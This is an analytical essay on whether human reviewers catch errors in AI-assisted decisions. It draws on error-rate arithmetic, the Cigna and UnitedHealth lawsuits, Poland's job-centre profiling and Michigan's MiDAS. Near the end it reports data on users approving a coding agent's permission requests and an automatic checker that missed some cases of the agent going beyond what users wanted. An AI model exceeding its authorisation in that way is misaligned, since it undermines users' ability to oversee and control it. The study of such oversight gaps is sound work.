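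Dratsch also proposed accountability as a remedy. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports his view that users who feel responsible for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. Naming an approver would therefore have some practical value, but only if the approver has the means to check. The studies of named audit partners suggest expecting only a modest benefit.

### When does review work?

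Sánchez offers a plausible reason why breast screening succeeds and written diagnosis often doesn't. A screening tool marks a spot on an image, and a trained radiologist can judge it in seconds. A chatbot supplies a finished diagnosis in confident prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing the patient from scratch. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. It would also explain why missed cancers caused so much trouble in the Nottingham study, since a reader has to search the whole image to find a spot the tool didn't mark.

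The successful cases had other advantages. The people identifying birds were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and the best bail judges apparently used information that the algorithm did not have. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the riskiest images, where a mistake was most likely. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. In the housing case, the tool could collect the records while the officer, instead of approving a finished score, confirms whose they are and works out the rent the applicant would pay.

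Reviewers may also do better in real work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that doctors caught errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

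### Do the results apply to newer models?

Most of these studies used systems that are now out of date, because models improve faster than researchers can run trials. The main finding still holds in the studies of generative AI. People working with AI fell short of the better of person or AI alone by 0.23 in the older studies and by 0.35 in the generative AI ones. The margins of error overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown.

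Review will probably get harder as models improve. More tasks will resemble the fake hotel reviews, where the AI beat the people checking it, and fewer will resemble the bird task. Errors will also be rarer, which makes reviewers less vigilant. In both ChatGPT trials, researchers inserted the errors. A strong model's own errors may be harder to spot, because they will tend to occur in cases that are hard for doctors too. It is less certain that fluent writing makes people more deferential. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

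Rare errors are also hard to study. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, researchers need about 5,000 real cases to see how reviewers handle 50 errors. Planting more errors reduces the number of cases needed but changes what the experiment measures. The Nottingham readers faced AI mistakes in 28 of 60 cases, which should have given them reason to stay alert. They still missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed.

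## What can approval records show about the quality of review?

An approval log typically holds the reviewer's name, the time of approval and any change to the result, and sometimes how long the case was open. An auditor can use it to calculate an override rate and an average time per case. These figures can show that a review barely took place, but they can't establish that a review worked, because the organisation, unlike the experimenters who planted errors, usually doesn't know which outputs its reviewers should have rejected.

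### Errors left after review

Suppose a screening tool recommends 10,000 refusals to landlords in a year, and 400 of those recommendations are wrong, so its error rate, *e*, is 4%. Housing officers review every recommendation and either approve or reverse it.

The error rate after review combines the errors that officers miss, which depend on the detection rate *d*, with those they introduce, which depend on the false override rate *f*:

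*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review therefore helps only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. The formula applies to yes-or-no decisions, where reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

If the officers catch 40% of the errors, a little less than the most experienced radiologists managed in the mammography experiment, they correct 160 and miss 240. If they also reverse 1% of the 9,600 correct recommendations, they add 96 errors, leaving 336 wrong decisions. If they reverse 2%, they add 192, leaving 432, which is more than the 400 there would be without review. They break even when they reverse one in 60 correct recommendations.

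Small changes in the false override rate, *f*, matter so much because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. Cutting *f* from 2% to 1% prevents as many errors as raising the detection rate from 40% to 64%.

The calculation weights all errors equally, but a landlord may not. The officers who reverse 2% of the correct recommendations prevent 160 wrongful refusals and create 192 unsuitable tenancies. Their review is still worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone a home is more than 1.2 times as bad as letting to someone who falls behind on the rent.

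### The same log, three different results

When the officers reverse 1% of the correct recommendations, their log contains 256 overrides, of which 160 were right and 96 were wrong. The log doesn't record which were right, so the same 256 entries are consistent with very different outcomes.

| Overrides that were right | Overrides that were wrong | Wrong decisions remaining, from 400 |
|---|---|---|
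| 256 | 0 | 144 |
| 160 | 96 | 336 |
| 0 | 256 | 656 |

Review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. The table also assumes we know that the tool made 400 errors, but the log doesn't record that number either. The override rate gives one equation with three unknowns: 2.56% = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that reviewers override, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they override.

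This makes any fixed target for overrides hard to defend. In the Insurance Thought Leadership article, Hor suggests that insurers who process more than 95% of cases straight through should ask whether human judgment is missing. That is a sensible question, but 95% would be a poor limit on reviewers' approval rates. If a tool is wrong 4% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 96% of its outputs. Requiring that reviewer to override 5% would produce 100 wrong overrides in every 10,000 decisions. Colorado's rule on overrides creates a similar but weaker pressure to override correct outputs.

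The number of overrides in the log is the maximum number of errors reviewers could have corrected. If officers overrode 50 recommendations and an independent check finds that the tool made 400 errors, at least 350 went uncorrected.

Comparing reviewers' override rates can reveal more about their errors. Suppose an association assigns files at random, and one officer overrides the AI on 1% of them while another does so on 8%. Their files are alike, so the correct override rate should be about the same for both. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least about 7%, though the log doesn't show how the errors are divided between them.

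### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known record of reviewing time comes from the American health insurer Cigna. More than a decade ago, it built a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it and marks mismatches for denial. In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

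PxDx works from a fixed list and is much simpler than a modern AI model. Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is even an "algorithm". But the doctors, like Keller, had the job of approving what a machine had already produced.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, and the 121,000 that one medical director signed in the two months would take about 8,000. Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to authorise care in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do those cases properly in that time.

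The savings depended on this speed. Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay claims for inexpensive tests than to review them. In 2014 its officials estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than a proper review would have cost.

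Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, defended it to ProPublica as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

Muney's defence is serious, because a denial that takes 1.2 seconds can still be correct. If the list is medically sound and the claim is coded correctly, reading the file may not change the decision. The time record is strong evidence that no doctor exercised judgment on the individual patient, but someone would have to examine a sample of the denials to find out how many were wrong.

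A slower review can also fail. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The internal appeal would have looked careful in a log, which would have recorded a different reviewer, a longer review and a written reason.

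### Does pushing a button count as deciding?

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients sued Cigna in California. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that a medical director had decided, since the patients themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to issue the denials.

Judge Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that when a plan requires a medical director to make the decision, it is not enough for an algorithm to decide while the director "pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, he had to accept the patients' allegations about the review process as true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way.

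The same order dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. They could still argue that Cigna had broken its promise about who would decide, but they could not argue, on those pleadings, that its decisions were wrong.

A log can be good evidence of which process handled a claim even when it is poor evidence of how well anyone reviewed it. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates its own letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so those three lost their right to challenge the system.

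Although the case began in July 2023, it is still at an early stage. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by late August. The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and the pressure to agree

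A similar case against UnitedHealth concerns what happens before a doctor sees the file. The company's naviHealth subsidiary uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care they will need after leaving hospital. Customers of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people, sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' decisions. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when his rehabilitation coverage ended after about 19 days.

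UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, who may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, physicians who must review each patient's clinical information before denying coverage. The memorandum calls nH Predict a "care support tool" for planning.

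On that account, every denial has a qualified named approver. But a target can influence the decision before the file reaches that person. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average, staff could give one patient more days only by giving others fewer. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint alleges the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions.

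Potter writes as a critic of the insurance industry, and no court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a low override rate at naviHealth would partly measure how much staff feared the consequences of disagreeing. A log entry does not show whether a reviewer agreed out of conviction or fear.

The 90% error rate often quoted for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denied claims. Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the other 99,800 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. A low appeal rate doesn't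 show that the denials were correct, either. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, and former employees told ProPublica that many people would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars instead.

### What the Lokken plaintiffs can find out

In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota held that federal Medicare law overrode most of the claims against UnitedHealth. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about care. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs can argue about who made the decisions.

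The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also produce its AI Review Board's documents about the tool and records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who made care recommendations. For 300 patients, it must name the medical directors and coordinators involved in the decision to end coverage.

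These records could show whether reviewers were free to disagree, which an approval log cannot. But Magistrate Judge Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. She also rejected, as too broad, a request for documents about whether the tool complied with accepted medical standards. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about the reviewers than about the quality of the predictions.

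The order's one before-and-after comparison comes from a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise suggests that the new arrangement changed decisions, although stricter decisions could in principle be more accurate.

According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of the plaintiffs' damages is how much customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the review they were promised. By that measure, someone whose denial was medically correct could still have lost money. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators, but the plaintiffs objected in August that it was too late to do so.

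*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the court extended UnitedHealth's deadline for producing the documents to 29 April 2026. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to proceed as a class and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027.

### California's clinician rule

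California has put a similar promise into law. The state already required a competent licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely partly on that rule. SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, expressly applies the rule to software. An AI tool may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must use the patient's medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Insurers must also review its performance periodically.

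The law sets deadlines for finishing a review but no minimum time to spend on it. Judge Drozd was interpreting health plans, not SB 1120, but his reasoning would probably apply to the statute, which also requires the clinician to make the decision. If so, a log showing an average of 1.2 seconds per review would be strong evidence of a violation. An insurer whose clinicians spent four minutes on each file and still followed the tool every time would be much harder to challenge.

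SB 1120 would probably not help patients like Lokken, even in California, because the Medicare Act displaces most state law on Medicare Advantage plans.

### Poland's 0.58%

An extremely low override rate shows that reviewers could have corrected mistakes in only a small share of cases. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. People in the third profile had access to much less help. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. It listed lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief in the software's objectivity among the reasons.

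At that rate, staff corrected at most 58 profiles in every 10,000. That would be fewer than 6% of the errors if 10% of the profiles were wrong, but it could be all of them if only 0.5% were. Nobody published an error rate, and one would be hard to interpret because there was no agreed way to tell which profile was right for a person. With so few corrections, staff were very unlikely to have been an important safeguard unless the software was already excellent.

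Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set out which data to collect in a regulation, when the constitution required a statute. The government abandoned profiling the following year. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to publish evidence that people can oversee it. Such a rule would have required the Polish ministry to test its staff on cases with known answers before launching the system, instead of discovering the override rate afterwards.

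### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan is one of the few places where officials later checked the decisions themselves. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies between workers' claims and other records. For almost two years, it issued many findings of fraud with no human involvement. People had to repay their benefits with heavy penalties, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds.

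Robert Charette's 2018 account in *IEEE Spectrum* describes a review of MiDAS fraud findings in which 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings with some human involvement. Other accounts often give the error rate without human involvement as 93%, but that figure comes from an early, smaller check of 22,427 fully automated findings. Comparing 85% with 44% is fairer because both figures come from the same review.

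The figures don't show that the staff halved the error rate. Suppose both groups of cases had started out alike, with 85 false accusations and 15 true ones in every 100, and the staff had kept all the true ones. To bring the false share down to 44%, they would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 false accusations, or 86%. Few reviewers in the experiments detected errors at close to that rate. More likely, the cases that reached staff were different to begin with. A count of the accusations that staff dismissed would help settle the question, but the published figures cover only findings of fraud.

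Human involvement plainly did not make the findings reliable. About 9,900 false findings of fraud had passed through somebody's hands.

### When output grows faster than reviewing time

Michigan's agency and Cigna both used software to process more cases than their staff could examine. AI tools now create the same problem in ordinary office work. If an officer has six hours a day for reviewing and 60 files arrive, each file can have six minutes. If an AI tool doubles the number of files, the association can hire someone, let a backlog build up or stop reviewing some of them. Otherwise, each file gets three minutes, and the approval log will show twice as many completed reviews.

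More accurate tools add to the pressure. At four minutes each, reviewing 10,000 recommendations takes about 667 hours. If 400 are wrong and officers catch 40% of the errors, each correction takes a little over four hours of reviewing. If the tool improves until only 100 are wrong and officers still catch 40%, each correction takes almost 17 hours. A manager looking for savings will see that officers almost never change a recommendation, and will be inclined to give them more files.

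Software companies are well ahead of housing associations in human review, because programmers normally check each other's code before it goes into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

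The unchanged share of changes that were reversed is better evidence than an approval rate because it records what happened after approval, and it counts against the view that faster output must mean worse results. But a company reverses a change only when someone notices a problem, so the share leaves out undetected faults. With twice as many changes, the same share also means twice as many reversals. Software also has automatic tests that catch many mistakes whether or not a reviewer does. Housing refusals have no comparable tests, and a refused applicant can rarely show later that they would have paid the rent.

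People who use AI agents face the same pressure. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Like the 256 overrides, this rate is ambiguous. The agent may have mostly asked to do sensible things, or users may have stopped reading the requests.

Anthropic responded by building an automatic checker that could approve routine actions in the user's place, and tested it on actions whose status was already known. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second figure is rough because the sample is so small. The two results correspond to *f* and 1 − *d*, which can't be calculated for the human users from their 93% approval rate.

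Many users had already stopped approving each step. In usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had moved from acting as a gate to acting as a switch. Approval records from automatically approved sessions contain no human judgments, so anyone assessing the oversight would have to look at when users interrupted and what they let pass.

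## Is there reason to require a human who does not improve accuracy?

A person who catches few of an AI's errors may still be worth having for another reason, such as explaining the decision or taking responsibility for it. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy, and note that a regulator may knowingly accept worse performance for the sake of another value. But each role requires different things of the person, so if a rule doesn't name the role, nobody can check whether the person is filling it.

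### What the other purposes require

Crootof and colleagues point out that a person there to correct errors must be able to change the result. A person there to give reasons needs insight into the output but not the power to change it. Without that insight, the explanation is only a rationalisation. A person whose real function is to absorb blame needs only to be present. The table extends this reasoning to other roles and applies it to Keller, the housing officer.

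| Purpose | What the person needs | Does Keller serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Insight into what produced the output | No; the screen gives one line about income |
| Taking responsibility fairly | Power, information, judgment and time | No; overriding needs a manager's consent |
| Slowing the process down | Enough time per case to limit the pace | Hardly, with sixty files waiting |
| Taking over when the system fails | The ability to decide without it | Perhaps, if officers still practise |
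| Preserving the applicant's dignity | Attention to the applicant and, on most accounts, power to respond | No |
| Preserving a job, or showing that something has been done | Presence | Yes |

Slowing decisions down is the purpose that requires the least skill from a human reviewer. Regulators could, for example, restrain high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade. A compulsory delay would have the same effect and cost less, so this purpose alone rarely justifies a reviewer.

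Organisations don't always admit which purpose they have in mind. Professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors, and Crootof and colleagues object that this argument hides the alternative of demanding better algorithms. They recommend that lawmakers state the human's role or require the system's designers to state it. With an automated truck, everyone involved should know whether the driver is there to correct mistakes, to keep a job or to take the blame.

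### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expected the argument that humans catch errors to "wear thin" as machines improved, so they looked for a more lasting reason to require a human. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. A juror could one day be a defendant, and knowing this affects how the juror judges. A machine does not face that prospect, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot jurors only once the legal system has robot defendants.

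Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that this reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in another way. For instance, if reversibility matters because it restrains cruelty, strict limits on sentences might restrain an AI judge just as well. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) answer in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a judge's own vulnerability makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

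A program can reduce a sentence when it finds certain facts. Whether that counts as mercy depends on whether mercy is the lighter sentence or someone's choice to forgo a harsher one. Many defendants would care mostly about the sentence. But if the choice itself matters, greater accuracy can't replace it, so this argument holds up better than the one about errors as programs become more accurate.

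The argument supports requiring a human only if that person really judges the case. Keller may well rent a home and could one day face the same screening tool, but an officer who can't override the tool can't be lenient. The argument also fits some decisions much better than others. Its main example is the criminal jury, and it has little bearing on whether a scan shows a tumour.

Reviewers can also use their discretion to be harsher. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites studies in which American judges often detained people whom a risk tool had recommended for release, and were more punitive towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. A rule could let reviewers depart from the output only in the affected person's favour. UnitedHealth says its care coordinators work this way, since they may approve care but not deny it. Such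 a rule works less well when two applicants want the same flat, because favouring one means refusing the other.

### Someone who understands the system and answers for it

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of meaningful human control with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Crick (2026) summarises both in *Human rights in the loop*.

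Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed to do this because it had learned to detect snow. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, so neither satisfies the condition. The housing tool could easily leave the same gap. Its developer knows that it predicts missed payments on debts of every kind but may regard refusals as the landlord's business, while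 Keller answers for refusals without knowing what the score predicts.

This account doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions. The responsible person can be far away and may have acted months earlier. A director who studied the tool before buying it, and who expects to answer for its effects, would come closer to satisfying the tracing condition than Keller does. The account therefore supports making senior people responsible more than it supports adding a sign-off. Meaningful control also doesn't make a system good, because the person in control may be using it for a bad purpose.

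### Someone who can hear an objection

Crick, the chief scientific adviser at a British government department, writes in a personal capacity that humans other than the operator matter too. The person affected has to know that AI played a part, get reasons, have a way to challenge the decision, and obtain a remedy if the challenge succeeds. The reviewer needs both permission and the practical power to act on the challenge in time.

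In *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, Guillaud (2026) retells what happened when the researcher Antonio Aloisi was on standby for a flight that the airline's algorithm had overbooked. Staff were at the gate to help, but the two free seats went to the first two people on the list, and nobody considered the passengers' circumstances. Aloisi concluded that the human in the loop was only a spokesperson for the algorithm.

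Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. By that standard, the airline treated its standby passengers with respect when an employee applied the list, which is hard to believe. In the weaker version, a human decision-maker matters because they can consider the affected person's circumstances or let that person contest the decision. This version is more convincing, and one can test it by checking how often objections have changed decisions.

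The need to hear objections is also a stronger reason to offer good review on request than to have someone approve every case. Most people who receive the decision they wanted have no objection. Those who do object need a reviewer with time to hear them, and an association whose officers click through every file will have less time for appeals.

### Do people see human decisions as fairer?

One possible reason is that people rate human judges as fairer than AI judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found this "human-AI fairness gap" in two experiments, and Lat mentions it in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret, because people then rated it as fairer. Some of what people value in a human judge may therefore be the chance to speak and to understand the result.

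Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But who or what decided mattered far less than whether the organisation had gathered the data for that decision or used data aggregated by a third party. If that holds for tenants, the association might gain more trust by dropping bought-in records than by adding an officer.

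In an online experiment published in 2021, Naomi Aoki found that people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told that a human would remain in the loop. This is a problem for justifying the requirement by perceived fairness, because the assurance can raise trust whatever the human does. An applicant who believes that an officer weighed the case carefully may also be less likely to appeal. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that oversight under the EU's AI Act is meant to encourage people to adopt AI by building trust, and asks whether it could lead them to trust systems that don't deserve it.

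### Green's case against the requirement

Of the 41 policies that Green surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three kinds of policy rely on oversight that people can't provide. An organisation can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions with a token reviewer. Discretion often makes results worse, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Under the policies on meaningful input, reviewers should also understand the system, but Green doubts that explanations or training can make their oversight reliable.

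Green's other objection is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame to the people operating them. For example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. According to Green, the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies had given them an unreliable tool.

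Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court approved the use of a risk score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that never changes a sentence is useless.

Green does not want algorithms to run alone. Under the proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing using an algorithm at all, and some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was. The agency would also have to show that people can oversee the system, by testing it in a laboratory with ordinary people and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. None of the surveyed policies required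 an agency to test how people and the algorithm worked together before using it.

This would put the burden on those who choose the system and create a record of what they knew. But councillors are busy too, and if they approve technical reports they haven't read, their approval will add very little scrutiny.

### Distrust and humanwashing

Johann Laux, who later helped devise the classification of gates and switches, argued in 2024 that organisations should assume a reviewer may lack competence or have bad incentives, and design the job around that assumption. Democracies treat officials in a similar way, limiting their terms, dividing their powers and letting courts review their decisions so that citizens don't have to rely on their goodwill. His paper's six principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's competence, accountability that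 courts can enforce, and transparency.

The housing association could apply some of Laux's principles by having someone outside the lettings team recheck a random sample of approvals, and by letting permission to use the tool lapse every year unless managers justified it again. It would then depend less on Keller's good faith. These measures would cost money, and extra checkers are of little use if each one assumes that another has looked at the file. The principles are mainly for public institutions, which courts and elected bodies already oversee, so private firms would have to set up more of the oversight themselves.

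Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for cases where organisations describe their reviewers in language that presents a system in the best light and leaves out its drawbacks. They suggest responding to any mention of a human in the loop by asking whether the human acts during training or during decisions, what effect the human supposedly has, and what evidence supports this. If the human has no evident effect on the decisions, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing.

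Their test can also cover purposes other than accuracy if the organisation names the effect it claims. An airline that says its gate staff help stranded passengers could report how often staff changed who got a seat. But the paper does not measure how common humanwashing is, and the research it cites on combining people and AI mostly concerns performance.

### What defenders can say

Defenders of the requirement can reply that Green's evidence is mostly about accuracy, so it has little bearing on reviewers whose job is to hear objections or show mercy. They can also argue that it is too broad to claim people can't oversee AI. Swedish radiologists did well with AI in the MASAI trial, and some of the reviewers who failed elsewhere lacked the time or information they needed. On this view, lawmakers should keep the requirement and improve reviewers' working conditions.

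The AI Act tries to do this by requiring providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on Keller's screen but has no control over the sixty files.

Article 14 of the Act presents oversight as a way to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and most people would take that as a promise that someone will catch dangerous mistakes. A defender who justifies the reviewer on other grounds, such as dignity, should write that purpose into the rule and stop offering the reviewer as evidence of safety. Green's concern about legitimacy would remain even then, because a perfect reviewer who corrected an unjust system's errors would make it harder to argue that nobody should use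 the system.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

If a benefits agency's system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and its reviewers catch 30 of those errors but reverse 1% of the correct decisions, the agency ends up with 169 errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the bail judges they studied also did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Whether the agency should accept the 69 extra errors depends on what it gets in return. Crootof and colleagues call it "debatably worthwhile" to give up accuracy for dignity, and "probably problematic" to do so to have someone to blame. They see no dignity at stake when a defence system shoots down a missile. In criminal sentencing, they think dignity and the need for reasons might justify keeping a judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

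Green would rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm for decisions that need little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. When a decision needs discretion, Green would leave it to people by default, even if the algorithm is trustworthy, and add the algorithm only where research shows that it helps. This division is sensible because an accurate prediction settles only part of a decision about bail or a tenancy. The housing tool might predict missed debt payments better than any officer and still not answer the question in the association's rules.

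In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an exception to the AI Act's power to intervene in a system, for cases where human interference would increase risks or harm the system's performance. The final Act left it out. Some aircraft makers have designed automation that can overrule the pilot, while others let the pilot overrule the automation.

The benefits agency could also limit its reviewers to correcting wrong facts and running the system again, without substituting their own predictions. That would give people a real hearing with little loss of accuracy. The agency could allow a full override when a reviewer identifies something relevant that the system did not consider, which is apparently how the best bail judges outperform the algorithm. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a tool that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor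 whose patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds should depart from the estimate, no matter how accurate it is on average.

Limiting the grounds for an override is better than making every override difficult. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override, a requirement Green thinks researchers should test. Such a rule discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, and Keller would have been right to override.

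Even a well-designed override would not fix the housing tool, which would still leave out vouchers in the next case. An officer who kept hearing complaints about this from applicants would need to reach someone with the authority to change the tool or stop using it.

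## What would show that the analysis behind a decision is sound?

Someone with the power to change the housing tool would want to know how often it goes wrong, which one applicant's file can't show. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and then has the system redesigned or retrained. Most evidence about the analysis comes from systemic oversight. Gathering that evidence takes far more work than approving a decision, and every method of gathering it has gaps.

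### Testing the tool on local cases

Validation starts with cases whose outcomes are already known. The association could take 1,000 tenants who moved in before it bought the tool, feed in only the records that existed when they applied, and compare the tool's recommendations with what happened over the following year.

Suppose a tenant-screening tool is tested on 1,000 past tenants and is wrong about 70 of them, including 30 of the 100 who had vouchers and 40 of the other 900. Nearly all of those 30 paid their rent, but the tool would have refused them. The overall error rate of 7% looks respectable and doesn't show this difference, so the analyst has to report errors for each group and distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful acceptances.

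The analyst also has to choose the right outcome to test against, which probably matters more than sample size. The tool might pass easily if any missed debt payment counted as a bad result, because its developer built it to predict missed debt payments. The association's rules are about whether someone will meet the obligations of a tenancy, so the test should measure rent arrears and other breaches of the tenancy.

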